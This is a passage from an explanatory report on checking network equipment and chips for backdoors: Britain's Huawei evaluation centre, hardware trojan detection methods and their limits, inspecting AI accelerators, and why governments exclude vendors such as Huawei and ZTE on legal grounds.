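Having the full code did not solve the problem, because Huawei could not build its own products the same way twice. Its engineers studied four products from different parts of the company and found the same fault in all of them. After much work with the centre, they managed a repeatable build of one, a piece of broadband equipment, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*. British operators could not use that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

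The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes faults in Huawei's build process. Huawei's build computers still contained files from earlier builds. Many of the tools were long out of date, and some could produce different output from the same code. Components with the same version number differed. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings. By 2019 the centre and the NCSC doubted there was any point in continuing product by product, and wanted Huawei to redesign the whole process.

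Huawei did not do that, but it improved the process for particular products, and the centre verified eight builds during 2019. The NCSC called this a bespoke project for Britain and did not expect it to last. Huawei then promised binary equivalence for the official releases of all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The Board's 2021 report again gives a figure of eight builds, this time for 2020. No later published report shows whether Huawei kept its promise.

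Eight builds is a small number compared with the 42 products the centre evaluated in 2019. For a single product, the 5G base station, it had to analyse five versions because the four operators did not all use the same one. Huawei also issued patches that changed large parts of a product, so a match for one version was little evidence that the next would match.

### The verdicts and the defects

For its first three years, ending with its 2017 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board advised the government that the risks from Huawei had been "sufficiently mitigated". In July 2018 the Board said it could give "only limited assurance", mainly because nobody could trace the installed software back to the inspected code and because the maker of some critical components would soon stop supporting them.

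| Report | Binary equivalence | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Tools in development | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2016 | Early work "shows promise" | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | Huawei unable to repeat a build | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2018 | One product | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | Still one product, with checks on others unfinished | Limited assurance, no material progress |
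| 2020 | Eight builds | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2021 | Eight builds | No overall improvement in software quality |

The inspectors gave less assurance as they learned more about Huawei's software. The software itself had probably not got worse in 2018, since the Board had already written in 2016 that its quality was below good industry practice. The centre's early verdicts look generous in hindsight, because it reached them without the full source code or any proof that the code it had was the code in use.

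The most detailed evidence comes from a comparison of two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station. The newer version was supposed to include all the company's improvements. The centre looked, for example, at OpenSSL, a free library that many products use for encryption and that needs regular updates. The older version contained 70 full copies of it, in four different releases, and 304 partial copies. Huawei had cut these to six full and 17 partial copies in the newer version, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

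The centre also counted how often the code used functions that copy data without checking that it fits in the space available. Attackers commonly exploit these functions to get into a program, and Huawei's own rules prohibited them. On one circuit board that handled traffic from outside, the software used them directly about 1,200 times. They made up between 9% and 22% of all uses, depending on the type of function. In some places, programmers had redefined a safe function so that it ran the unsafe one. The NCSC thought some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

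Many products also relied on an old operating system from another company, in which all programs shared the same memory, so a single flaw could expose everything running on it. The operators and Huawei had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019. A year later about a quarter still needed work, which the Board considered remarkable progress during a pandemic.

Some repairs created new problems. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in fixed-broadband equipment, in code that directly handled users' traffic. Huawei fixed them on time, but in doing so added a command that switched off other protections.

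The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the increase to better detection and a few very badly written components. In both the 2019 and 2020 reports, it said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects, and blamed poor basic engineering. It warned that many kinds of attacker could exploit the defects.

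### Did the inspection work?

The NCSC described the discovery of flaws as a sign of "the model working properly" and still considered the arrangement the best way to manage the risk from Huawei. The operators knew about hundreds of flaws that they would otherwise have missed, and could arrange their networks to make the flaws harder to reach. The NCSC also knew the products well enough to direct repairs itself if necessary, which it did once in 2019. As far as it knew, nobody had exploited that year's flaws in Britain.

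Others were less reassured. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* pointed out that Huawei could still give inspectors a clean version of its software but install one with a backdoor. The Strategist's *Huawei* (2018), a commentary on an Australian think tank's website, warned that the Board's findings would not comfort anyone worried about the company. Australia was then deciding whether to let Huawei supply its 5G networks. The American law firm Skadden thought the technical detail strengthened US officials' case against Huawei, even though the Board had not blamed the Chinese state (*UK government issues report on Huawei* (2019)).

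The critics are right that the centre never showed that Huawei's products were free of backdoors. The NCSC's judgement about Chinese interference applied only to the defects the centre had found, not to code it had not seen or matched. Bad engineering also made that judgement harder, because a deliberate flaw would be very difficult to pick out among hundreds of ordinary mistakes.

The centre still found many serious weaknesses and got a large number of them fixed, which made British networks safer against any attacker, including China. This is a more modest result than proving that a vendor is trustworthy. It required about 40 security-cleared specialists, their own research programme and a vendor that handed over its source code. Few governments could arrange all of this for even one supplier.

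It is also hard to say how unusual Huawei's faults were. John Gilmore, a co-founder of the digital rights group EFF, wrote that the inspectors were finding security problems typical of the whole industry (Gilmore (2020), in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*). The NCSC disagreed, at least about the build process, and said a well-managed company would get repeatable builds as a matter of course. No public figures settle this, because Britain did not inspect Huawei's competitors in a similar way. By 2020 Huawei was the only vendor for which the NCSC had agreed a special strategy of this kind.

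Huawei accepted the Board's criticism in 2018 and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving how it developed software. The Board welcomed the money but said it had seen no credible plan for spending it. After the 2020 report, a Huawei spokesperson praised the "rigorous review" and called for all vendors to face an equally demanding one, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. The request served Huawei's interest, but it was also reasonable, since firewalls made by Juniper, an American company, had contained a backdoor.

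### Review centres that vendors run themselves

Some vendors have set up centres where governments and customers can examine their code. The Russian company Kaspersky announced its programme in October 2017, a month after the US government ordered federal agencies to remove its software, and opened its first centre in Zurich in 2018. Visitors can examine source code and updates, and can have a product rebuilt to compare it with the public version. Such centres offer some of what the Banbury centre was meant to provide, but visitors see the code under conditions the vendor sets and have much less time with it than a permanent staff would.

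The centres did not persuade the American government. In 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the sale of Kaspersky's software in the country. Kaspersky had offered to let an independent party check its products, but the department's main concern was that Russia could direct the company, which no review of existing code can rule out. Huawei opened a similar centre in Brussels in 2019, but several European countries still restricted its equipment.

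Code reviews have helped vendors where the buyer's government made a review a condition of sale. Reuters reported in 2017 that Cisco, IBM and SAP had allowed reviews of their source code because Russia required them before approving certain products. No government is publicly known to have lifted a ban because of what its experts saw at a vendor's own centre.

### The Banbury centre since 2021

In May 2019 the US put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts the export of American technology to the firms named on it. The listing also covered the centre, as part of Huawei's British subsidiary, and made it harder for the centre to obtain testing equipment. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre, with the NCSC's agreement, into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited. Huawei still owned it indirectly, and the rules on the centre's independence stayed the same.

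The sanctions also led Huawei to replace American components, so the centre would have had to spend more time on hardware and might have covered fewer products. Doubts about whether the centre could still give enough assurance contributed to Britain's decision in July 2020 to remove Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The centre still had work to do, because that decision left other Huawei equipment in place. According to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued*, operators could keep using Huawei equipment for up to 35% of the full-fibre broadband network.

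In its 2021 report, the last that the government is known to have published, the Board expected assurance to improve under a new telecoms security law. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cited a Telegraph story that Nadine Dorries, then the minister responsible for telecoms, had decided to shelve the next one. The inspectors in Banbury were still working at the time, but the public can no longer see what they find.

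## Searching a finished chip for hidden circuits

The inspectors in Banbury worked mainly on software. Even a perfect match between Huawei's source code and the installed program would not have shown whether anyone had altered the chips running it. Chips are harder to check because the buyer receives a finished object and cannot read it like source code.

Researchers have designed many hardware trojans (malicious changes to a chip's circuitry) to study them, but nobody is publicly known to have caught a factory putting one into a chip. In 2013 Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues wrote in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that none had been reported in practice, and no confirmed case appears to have become public since. The Supermicro story, which remains unconfirmed, concerned an extra chip on a circuit board. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that factories don't insert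 trojans, since few buyers look inside their chips and the methods for looking can miss a lot.

### What each method needs

A chip has a bottom layer of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and several layers of metal wiring above it. Designers usually combine ready-made blocks of transistors, called standard cells, instead of drawing each transistor. Each cell does a simple logical operation, and designers choose cells from a library of a few hundred types. A trojan could add cells, replace some of them or change something inside them.

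The simplest check is functional testing, in which a tester feeds the chip inputs and compares its outputs with the right answers. This needs only the chip and a description of what it should do. Manufacturers already do it to catch defects, but it is poorly suited to catching trojans. Becker and colleagues explain that engineers choose test inputs to exercise the circuits in the design, which don't include the trojan's. Testing every possible input would take too long. A circuit that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, and a machine testing a billion of them per second would need about 10^22 years. The self-tests built into some chips don't help either, because whoever alters the chip can also alter the test.

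A second method measures the chip's physical behaviour instead of its answers. Extra circuits use power, give off heat and can slow nearby signals. *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal et al., 2007) proposed measuring a few chips from a batch while they run the same calculations, and using the results to build a statistical fingerprint. Inspectors then take those chips apart to make sure they are clean, and compare the rest of the batch with the fingerprint. In simulations of power use, this detected trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. Agrawal and colleagues expected that finding smaller ones in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require designing the chips differently.

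If every chip in the batch contains the same trojan, the fingerprint will include the trojan's effects. Most comparisons therefore depend on either a chip known to be clean, which engineers call a golden chip, or a reference design, the trusted layout that the factory was supposed to follow. A small trojan can also be hard to detect because power use varies slightly from chip to chip. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* nevertheless favours external measurements of this kind for screening large numbers of chips, since they need no help from the designer and leave the chip intact.

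Analysts can also search the design files before anyone makes the chip. They usually work on the netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them, and look for circuits with no obvious purpose. They need the designer's files for this, and the search can't detect changes the factory makes later.

Many researchers have trained machine-learning programs to do this search, but their results look better than they are. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) re-examined the published results of an influential early detector by Hasegawa and colleagues. The detector found 82.6% of the trojan gates, but it also flagged about half of the harmless ones. About 95% of its alarms were false.

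Papers on newer detectors report much higher scores, mostly on Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with planted trojans. The collection includes several versions of the same circuit that differ mainly in the trojan. If researchers mix all the gates together and split them at random into training and test sets, they test the detection program on circuits nearly identical to those it was trained on. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, measured this effect using 16 files based on five circuits. One standard program found 94% of trojan gates after a random split, 73% when they kept one whole file out of the training data, and 55% when they kept out every version of a circuit. A second program's detection rate fell from 85% to 39%.

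The results also varied widely between circuits. Both programs found at least 92% of the trojan gates on one unfamiliar circuit, but at most 20% on another. Xiao and colleagues tested no industrial designs and warn that five circuits are too few to support general conclusions, though the results got worse on all five. False alarms would also be a problem. In the hardest test, the first program wrongly flagged 0.74% of harmless gates, which would mean about 740,000 false alarms in a design with 100 million gates.

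The most direct method is to photograph the chip's layers and compare the pictures with the layout. This shows the inspector what the factory made, and it doesn't depend on triggering the trojan. But it requires the layout and expensive equipment, and it normally destroys the chip.

### Four real chips under the microscope

The strongest public test of this method is a 2023 experiment by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, described in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office took part. Moos had designed several chips during his doctorate and had them manufactured, so the group had both the finished chips and their true layouts. They picked four, made with processes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer process with smaller features.

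Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the group altered the layouts because nobody can add cells to a finished chip. Comparing a chip with its layout reveals the same mismatch whichever one has changed. A "red team" made ten changes at random places in each layout, adding four cells and replacing six. A "blue team" then had to find the changes without knowing what or where they were.

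The blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the cells were exposed, then took thousands of pictures with a scanning electron microscope. Software stitched the pictures together, lined them up with the layout and cropped out the image of each cell. It checked for added cells by looking for signs of a working cell where the layout had only filler, and for replaced cells by comparing each cell with others that had the same label.

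| Process | Cells examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. It also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for people to check by eye. Dust and debris caused some of these, and on the 28 nm chip a single speck could cover a whole row of cells. Imaging each chip took between 23 and 53 hours, and running the software took another two to five.

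This is good evidence that imaging works when the inspector has the true layout. The chips were real, the searchers didn't know where the replacements were, and the group published its pictures and software so others could check them. But the areas examined were only about one to two square millimetres. The pictures showed the cells but not the wiring above them, which would have taken more preparation and imaging. The red team also chose its replacements at random, whereas a real attacker would choose carefully.

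*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) examines that last point using the same pictures. The paper first presents a better detector, which combines up to 50 examples of each type of cell into a clean model, so that noise in any one picture matters less. The detector then checks whether a different type would fit each cell better than the one on its label. It found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original team had missed. False alarms over replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip, but there were more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where bright spots in the pictures interfered with detection.

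So poor images had caused some of the trouble, and better analysis could make up for them. The second finding was worse for inspectors. In each of the four cell libraries, Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that do different things but look the same, or nearly the same, in images of this kind. The 28 nm library had the most, with five pairs that their method could not tell apart. Sharper images would not help much if the visible pattern is identical. The researchers expect the problem to get worse as features shrink, though they had only one library at each size.

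A designer can identify the look-alike cells in advance and leave them out of the chip, so that an attacker who used one would create a visible mismatch. For a small processor at 28 nm, this increased the area by only 0.013% and the power use by 0.022%. The designer has to do this before manufacture, so a buyer can't apply it to an existing chip. Designers can also arrange a layout so that it leaves less room for tampering. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes an exercise in which 23 designers in four teams tried to protect layouts for a 7 nm process, and even the best layouts still had some weaknesses.

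### Changes below the wiring

In 2013, Becker and colleagues argued that imaging could also miss a trojan made by changing only the dopants, the small amounts of other elements that manufacturers add to silicon to determine how each transistor behaves. All the wires and shapes would stay the same, so pictures of the chip would look normal. One of their examples was a weakened random number generator based on Intel's design. It passed its own self-test and NIST's statistical tests, although whoever had made the change could predict its output much more easily.

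A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues replied with *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014). They took a 180 nm test chip that used the same principle for a legitimate purpose, hiding circuits from people who might copy them. They polished it down to the layer just above the transistors and put it under an electron microscope. Regions with different dopants charge differently under the beam, and so look brighter or darker. The researchers could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon.

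Dopant changes can therefore be seen, but inspectors have to image an additional layer to find them, and telling all four combinations apart can take up to 16 times as many pictures. Sugawara and colleagues estimate that an encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates takes 77 pictures at low magnification, so the full check could take more than 1,200. Becker's group had already accepted that a dedicated setup might work, but doubted that it would be practical for millions of transistors. That doubt still looks reasonable. Dorschel's group expects that getting such pictures at an even quality across a whole chip will be costly and difficult.

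### A factory test function that looked like a backdoor

Comparing a chip with its layout can reveal only departures from the layout, so it misses hidden circuits that are in the layout itself. A 2012 dispute about the ProASIC3, an American chip that customers configure after buying it, illustrates this limit. Its maker, Actel, advertised the chip as very secure and suitable for military use. By 2012, Actel was part of another American company, Microsemi.

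Sergei Skorobogatov, of the University of Cambridge, and Christopher Woods, of a small company called Quo Vadis Labs, found functions in the chip that no manual mentioned and that a secret key protected. They recovered the key and found that it made it possible to read out a customer's design, which was supposed to be impossible. They called this a backdoor in their paper *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (2012).

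A draft of the paper leaked in May 2012, and bloggers soon claimed that Chinese factories were putting backdoors into American chips. Skorobogatov pointed out in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that the paper had not said this. In an earlier letter to governments, however, the researchers had opened with British officials' fears about China, noted that the chip was made there, and asked for money to develop their scanning method.

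Microsemi denied that the chip had any feature designed to bypass its security. It said that the researchers had found an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, and that this facility was disabled in every chip it shipped, according to Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012). The researchers replied that customers had to program a special setting to get full protection, and that nobody had told them about it. Skorobogatov later wrote that Microsemi had reviewed the findings with the researchers and confirmed that this was the factory test interface.

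In the end, the two sides largely agreed that the circuit was deliberate and undocumented, which is enough to meet NIST's definition of a backdoor. Nobody has shown that Microsemi meant it for anything except testing, or that a factory or a government added it. Chip makers commonly build in such functions because they need a way to examine faulty chips. Skorobogatov and Woods themselves said that an outsider can't distinguish a trojan, a designer's backdoor and an undocumented test feature, because the chip is a black box to them.

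The function's purpose made little difference to a customer with secrets in the chip, because anyone with the key and physical access could use it, and no software update could remove it from the silicon. Imaging would not have revealed the circuit as suspicious, because it was part of Actel's own design and the chip would have matched the layout.

### How many chips an inspector has to destroy

Since imaging destroys the chip, a buyer can examine only a sample and has to trust the rest. The buyer has to choose the sample at random after delivery, or the supplier could give the inspectors clean chips. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends combining destructive imaging with random selection.

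Suppose that somebody has altered a share f of the chips in a large shipment. A randomly chosen chip is clean with probability 1 − f, and k chips are all clean with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance that the sample contains at least one altered chip is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1% of the chips have been altered, the buyer has to examine about 300 for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If 0.1% have been altered, the buyer has to examine about 3,000. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only 90% of them, the chance of catching an altered chip in each examination falls from 1% to 0.9% in the first case, and the number of chips needed rises from about 300 to about 332. The 28 nm chip in Bochum took 36 hours to photograph. At that rate, one microscope would need about 15 months to photograph 300 chips.

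Small shipments need slightly smaller samples, but the buyer would still have to destroy about 260 chips from a shipment of 1,000 in which ten were altered. If an attacker has altered only one chip, perhaps because it is going to a particular ministry, the chance of catching it equals the share of the shipment that the buyer destroys.

A change made at the factory is more likely to affect every chip of a design, because the factory prints them all with the same set of masks, which work like stencils. Inspectors then need to examine only one chip, provided their method can detect the change. If it can't, examining more chips won't help.

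The 90% calculation assumes that the inspectors' failures are independent from chip to chip. This is true of failures caused by dust, which lands in a different place on each chip, so examining a second chip will probably reveal what the first examination missed. But a look-alike cell looks equally harmless on every chip, so 300 examinations would all produce the same wrong answer. A large sample therefore protects a buyer against someone who slips altered chips into a clean shipment, but the buyer needs a more sensitive method if the designer or factory alters every chip.

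### Looking inside without destroying the chip

Infrared imaging is an inexpensive way to see inside a chip without damaging it, so inspectors could use it on every chip. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a slightly modified digital camera can take pictures through the back of a chip that is already mounted on its board. Huang (2023) developed this method in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*. The pictures show only features of about a micrometre (1,000 nm) or larger, which is far too coarse for single transistors, but they can rule out large blocks of extra circuitry. Huang proposes combining the method with electrical self-tests, which could cover the finer details.

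X-rays can show much more. The sharpest X-ray pictures of chips, with a resolution of 4 nm, come from synchrotrons, particle accelerators the size of a large building that produce very intense beams. Only a limited number exist, and commercial laboratory machines reach 300 nm to 1 micrometre, according to Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*. Their group at NIST built a better laboratory instrument, and in February 2026 reported a resolution of 75 to 80 nm on a chip made with a 130 nm process. The instrument scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over ten hours, compared with about 240 hours with their previous detector, and they think two hours would have been enough.

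That is a large improvement, but the region was tiny. At the thickness they scanned, one square millimetre of chip would take nearly 2,800 such scans. The chip also no longer worked, because the researchers had thinned the sample until only six layers of circuitry and a little silicon remained. Newer synchrotron work has the same limitation. *BeST* (2026), published in November, describes three-dimensional imaging of part of a commercial 40 nm microcontroller at the DESY research centre in Hamburg, again after thinning the chip from the back. X-ray inspection of whole, working chips may become possible, but nobody has publicly demonstrated it at the level of detail needed to check every transistor in a modern chip.

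### What carries over to AI accelerators

AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computing for AI systems, are far bigger than anything in these experiments. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon. At the pace of the 28 nm test in Bochum, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph that area. The H100's successor, the Blackwell chip of 2024, has 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes both chips with processes that it markets as 4 nm. Such names no longer correspond to any real measurement, but the features are much smaller than at 28 nm, so inspectors would need higher magnification and many more pictures.

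A wealthy state could probably overcome this by buying dozens of microscopes, or faster models that use many electron beams at once. False alarms would be harder to manage. At the rate of the 28 nm test, a billion cells would produce about 245,000 of them, too many to check by eye. Better images and software would reduce the number, as work since 2023 has shown, but no public experiment has tested this at close to the scale of an accelerator.

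Comparing power use also works less well on larger chips. If a trojan must be at least one ten-thousandth the size of the main circuit to stand out, then on a Blackwell chip it would need about 20 million transistors, and an attacker could do a great deal with fewer.

The package also contains stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. Each stack is made of thin memory chips piled on top of one another, usually on a further chip that controls the stack. Other companies make these stacks, mainly SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Inspectors would have to take each stack apart and would need a separate reference design for the parts inside.

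The most serious obstacle for a foreign government is that chip layouts are secret. The team in Bochum could find 37 changes because one of its members had designed the chips. Nvidia and Huawei guard their layouts as trade secrets, and neither has an obvious reason to give them to a customer such as Malaysia. Without a layout, inspectors can compare several chips with one another, which would expose a change in a few of them but not one that they all share. They can also compare the repeated computing units within an accelerator, but a trojan in the unit's design would be in every copy.

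If the vendor did provide the layout, inspectors could in principle check whether the factory had followed it. This would help Nvidia, or the American government, which may well trust Nvidia more than a factory abroad. A government that mistrusts the designer would still have to work out what billions of transistors are for, and whether an odd-looking circuit is a test function or a backdoor. It would be much more likely to succeed with a small chip that was made by an older process, had a published layout, and was simple enough for even two rival states to each inspect.

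## Excluding a vendor without proof of a backdoor

A government that cannot check a product well enough can instead judge its supplier by considering who could order the company to misuse its equipment and whether the company could refuse. The United States, Australia, Britain and several EU countries have restricted the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE on these grounds, though none of them has published proof that either company planted a backdoor. Officials call suppliers restricted on these grounds high-risk vendors, whether or not anyone has found a backdoor.

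### The House report of 2012

In October 2012 the US House Intelligence Committee advised American companies to stop buying network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It had investigated the two vendors for 11 months, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chinese telecoms firms pose national security risk, US intelligence committee claims*.

The committee did not test any equipment and wrote that it lacked the expertise to do so. It asked the companies about their owners, their financing, their links with the Chinese state and army, and the Communist Party committees inside them. It found the answers vague and incomplete and counted this against the companies. It concluded that China had the means, opportunity and motive to use the companies for spying or sabotage, and that Chinese law would oblige them to cooperate.

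Huawei had suggested that outside experts could examine its products, as they already did in Banbury. The committee rejected this. It thought that finding every serious flaw in a complex product would be an enormous task, and that finding flaws a clever insider had hidden would be virtually impossible. It also distrusted evaluations that the vendor pays for, and pointed out that a check before delivery does not cover later changes. Britain's Oversight Board ran into several of these problems over the following years.

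Huawei replied that the committee had "failed to provide clear information or evidence" for its concerns. The public report did largely lack such evidence, since the committee put its more sensitive material in a classified annex. Reuters reported the same month that a separate White House review had found no clear evidence that Huawei had spied for China, though officials still thought its equipment was risky because it had so many flaws.

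Evasive answers are weak evidence of a backdoor. A Chinese company might refuse to discuss its Communist Party committee for many reasons, including fear of its own government. But a company that can't refuse its government's demands about what to tell foreign legislators probably can't refuse other demands either, and this was the legislators' main concern.

### Australia's two grounds

Australia kept Huawei out of its national broadband network in 2012, and in August 2018 it excluded Huawei and ZTE from its 5G mobile networks. Engadget (2018), citing the Financial Times, reported that no other country had explicitly barred its phone companies from working with the two firms. US restrictions at the time covered only government agencies, their staff and their contractors.

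In their joint statement, *Government provides 5G security guidance to Australian carriers*, the ministers Morrison and Fifield (2018) named neither company, did not mention China and announced no formal ban. A new law was about to require phone companies to protect their networks against unauthorised access and interference. The ministers told them that they might fail in this duty if they used vendors "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" that conflicted with Australian law. This exposure to foreign orders was the first ground for the decision.

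The second ground was technical. A mobile network has a core, which checks who users are, routes their calls and data, and handles billing. It also has an edge, the radios and other equipment that connect phones to the core. In older networks, an operator could buy the core from a trusted vendor and use a less trusted one at the edge, where equipment had less control over the network. In 5G, according to Morrison and Fifield, sensitive functions would gradually move towards the edge until the distinction disappeared. An attacker could then use equipment at the edge to bypass the core's protections. The government had found "no combination of technical security controls" that reduced the risk enough.

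Simeon Gilding, who had run signals intelligence and offensive operations at the Australian Signals Directorate, described in 2020 how the agency reached this view. Its staff imagined they could direct a company supplying 5G equipment and worked out what they could do with that power. They then wrote pages of possible defences but could not find a set that would stop them. This is better evidence than a general worry about China, because breaking into networks was their job. But the agency has not published the exercise, so outsiders can't tell which defences it considered or how strict a standard it applied.

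British specialists knew the same technology but disagreed about the second ground. In January 2020 the NCSC held that operators in Britain could keep the core separate from the edge for the foreseeable future. The British government therefore barred high-risk vendors from the core and from sites near nuclear and military facilities, and limited them to 35% of the rest. The two countries largely agreed about China's power over Huawei but differed over how far an operator could contain a vendor it did not trust.

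Huawei said it would never give Australian customers' data to Chinese spy agencies, according to AOL's *Australia bans Huawei from 5G network over security concerns* (2018). The promise could not resolve the government's doubt about whether Huawei would be free to keep it.

### Laws that can compel a company to help

The Chinese law that governments cite most often is the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn of it secret. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. The House committee had relied on an older state security law with similar duties, and the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 obliges network operators to give technical support to the security services. Since September 2021, makers of network products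 have had to report newly discovered flaws to China's industry ministry within 48 hours. The state may learn from these reports how to exploit a product before customers abroad have repaired it, even if nobody has planted a backdoor.

Chinese officials read the 2017 law more narrowly. They point to the words "in accordance with the law" and to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. In March 2019 Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said that China had never asked its companies to spy on other countries and never would. Huawei had already given American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that no Chinese law lets the authorities order an equipment maker to install backdoors.

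Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, answered in 2019 that the wording mattered much less than Zhong Lun assumed. In his view, a Chinese company cannot realistically resist the state's security services, because the courts are not independent of the Communist Party and would not protect the company. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law is ambiguous, and governments have sometimes quoted it as though it mentioned backdoors. Clarke's argument is stronger than one based on the wording because it would hold even if the law did not exist.

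The United States also compels companies to help its intelligence agencies. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets the government order American communications providers to help it monitor foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures each year but not each foreign target, and the companies must keep the orders secret. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data under a valid legal order even if they store it in another country. Australia passed its own law in December 2018, less than four months after its 5G decision. It lets officials order a company to build a new way to access a suspect's data, although they may not demand a "systemic weakness" that would endanger other users.

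American companies can fight such orders in court. Yahoo challenged a surveillance order in 2007 and lost. Apple publicly refused in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's phone, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. It is hard to imagine Huawei doing the same in China. The difference is smaller for a buyer in a third country, because Section 702 gives foreigners abroad far less protection than it gives Americans. In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending Europeans' data to the US, partly for this reason. The judges based their ruling on what American law permitted and did not need proof that a particular company had misused anyone's data.

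*5G and National Security*, a paper from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, compared distrust of Chinese vendors with distrust of American online services after the NSA revelations of 2013. The paper predicted that future security reviews would focus more on a foreign state's control over its vendors than on the vendors themselves. China has since raised similar concerns about American AI chips.

A state doesn't need a law to get help from a company. The CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG, and the NSA reportedly paid RSA. A government judging a vendor therefore has to consider not only the laws that apply to the company, but also who owns it, who finances it and what would happen to managers who refused to help.

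### What a clean test is worth

The case for judging the supplier can be put in numbers. Let p be the probability, before any test, that a product has a backdoor. Let d be the detection rate, the chance that the test finds a backdoor if there is one, and suppose that the test never raises a false alarm. A product passes if it has no backdoor, which has probability 1 − p, or if it has one that the test misses, which has probability p(1 − d). These add up to 1 − pd. After a clean test, the probability of a backdoor is therefore

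p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If p is 10%, 100 out of 1,000 such products have a backdoor. A test with a detection rate of 90% catches 90 of them. Of the 910 products that pass, ten have a backdoor, or about 1%. A test with a detection rate of 20% catches only 20, so 80 of the 980 that pass have a backdoor. That is about 8%, only slightly below the buyer's initial estimate of 10%.

To decide whether to replace the equipment, the buyer can multiply this probability by the loss it would expect from a backdoor and compare the result with the cost of replacement. Suppose the loss is $50 billion and replacement costs $2 billion. The expected loss is about $0.5 billion after the good test, which favors keeping the equipment, and about $4.1 billion after the poor test, which favors replacing it.

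The vendor can also add a backdoor later, through an update. Suppose there is a 5% chance of this happening while the equipment is in use, whatever the test showed.

| Detection rate | Chance of a backdoor after a clean test | Expected loss | Chance including later updates | Expected loss including later updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | $5.0 billion | 14.5% | $7.3 billion |
| 20% | 8.2% | $4.1 billion | 12.8% | $6.4 billion |
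| 90% | 1.1% | $0.5 billion | 6.0% | $3.0 billion |
| 100% | 0% | $0 | 5.0% | $2.5 billion |

With these numbers, replacement is the better choice even after a perfect test, because the test covers only the product as it was on the day of testing. Inspecting every update would help, but the Banbury centre struggled to match even a few software versions to their source code. The chance of a bad update depends almost entirely on who can direct the vendor and what they want, which is why Australia's first ground matters so much.

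All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured p for Huawei or any other vendor, and detection rates are known only for narrow experiments, such as the search of four chips in Bochum. The loss is especially uncertain because it depends on how a backdoor is used. Quiet spying might cause little harm that the country would ever notice, but shutting down its phone networks during a war could cost far more than $50 billion. If the loss were $10 billion, the buyer should keep the equipment in every row of the table.

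The calculation also assumes that the new equipment is free of backdoors. If the replacement vendor's products have a 5% chance of containing one, then replacing equipment that passed the poor test reduces the risk only from 8.2% to 5%. This cuts expected losses by about $1.6 billion, which is less than the $2 billion the replacement costs. A government therefore has to judge the alternative vendor by the same standard.

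### Britain, the United States and Germany

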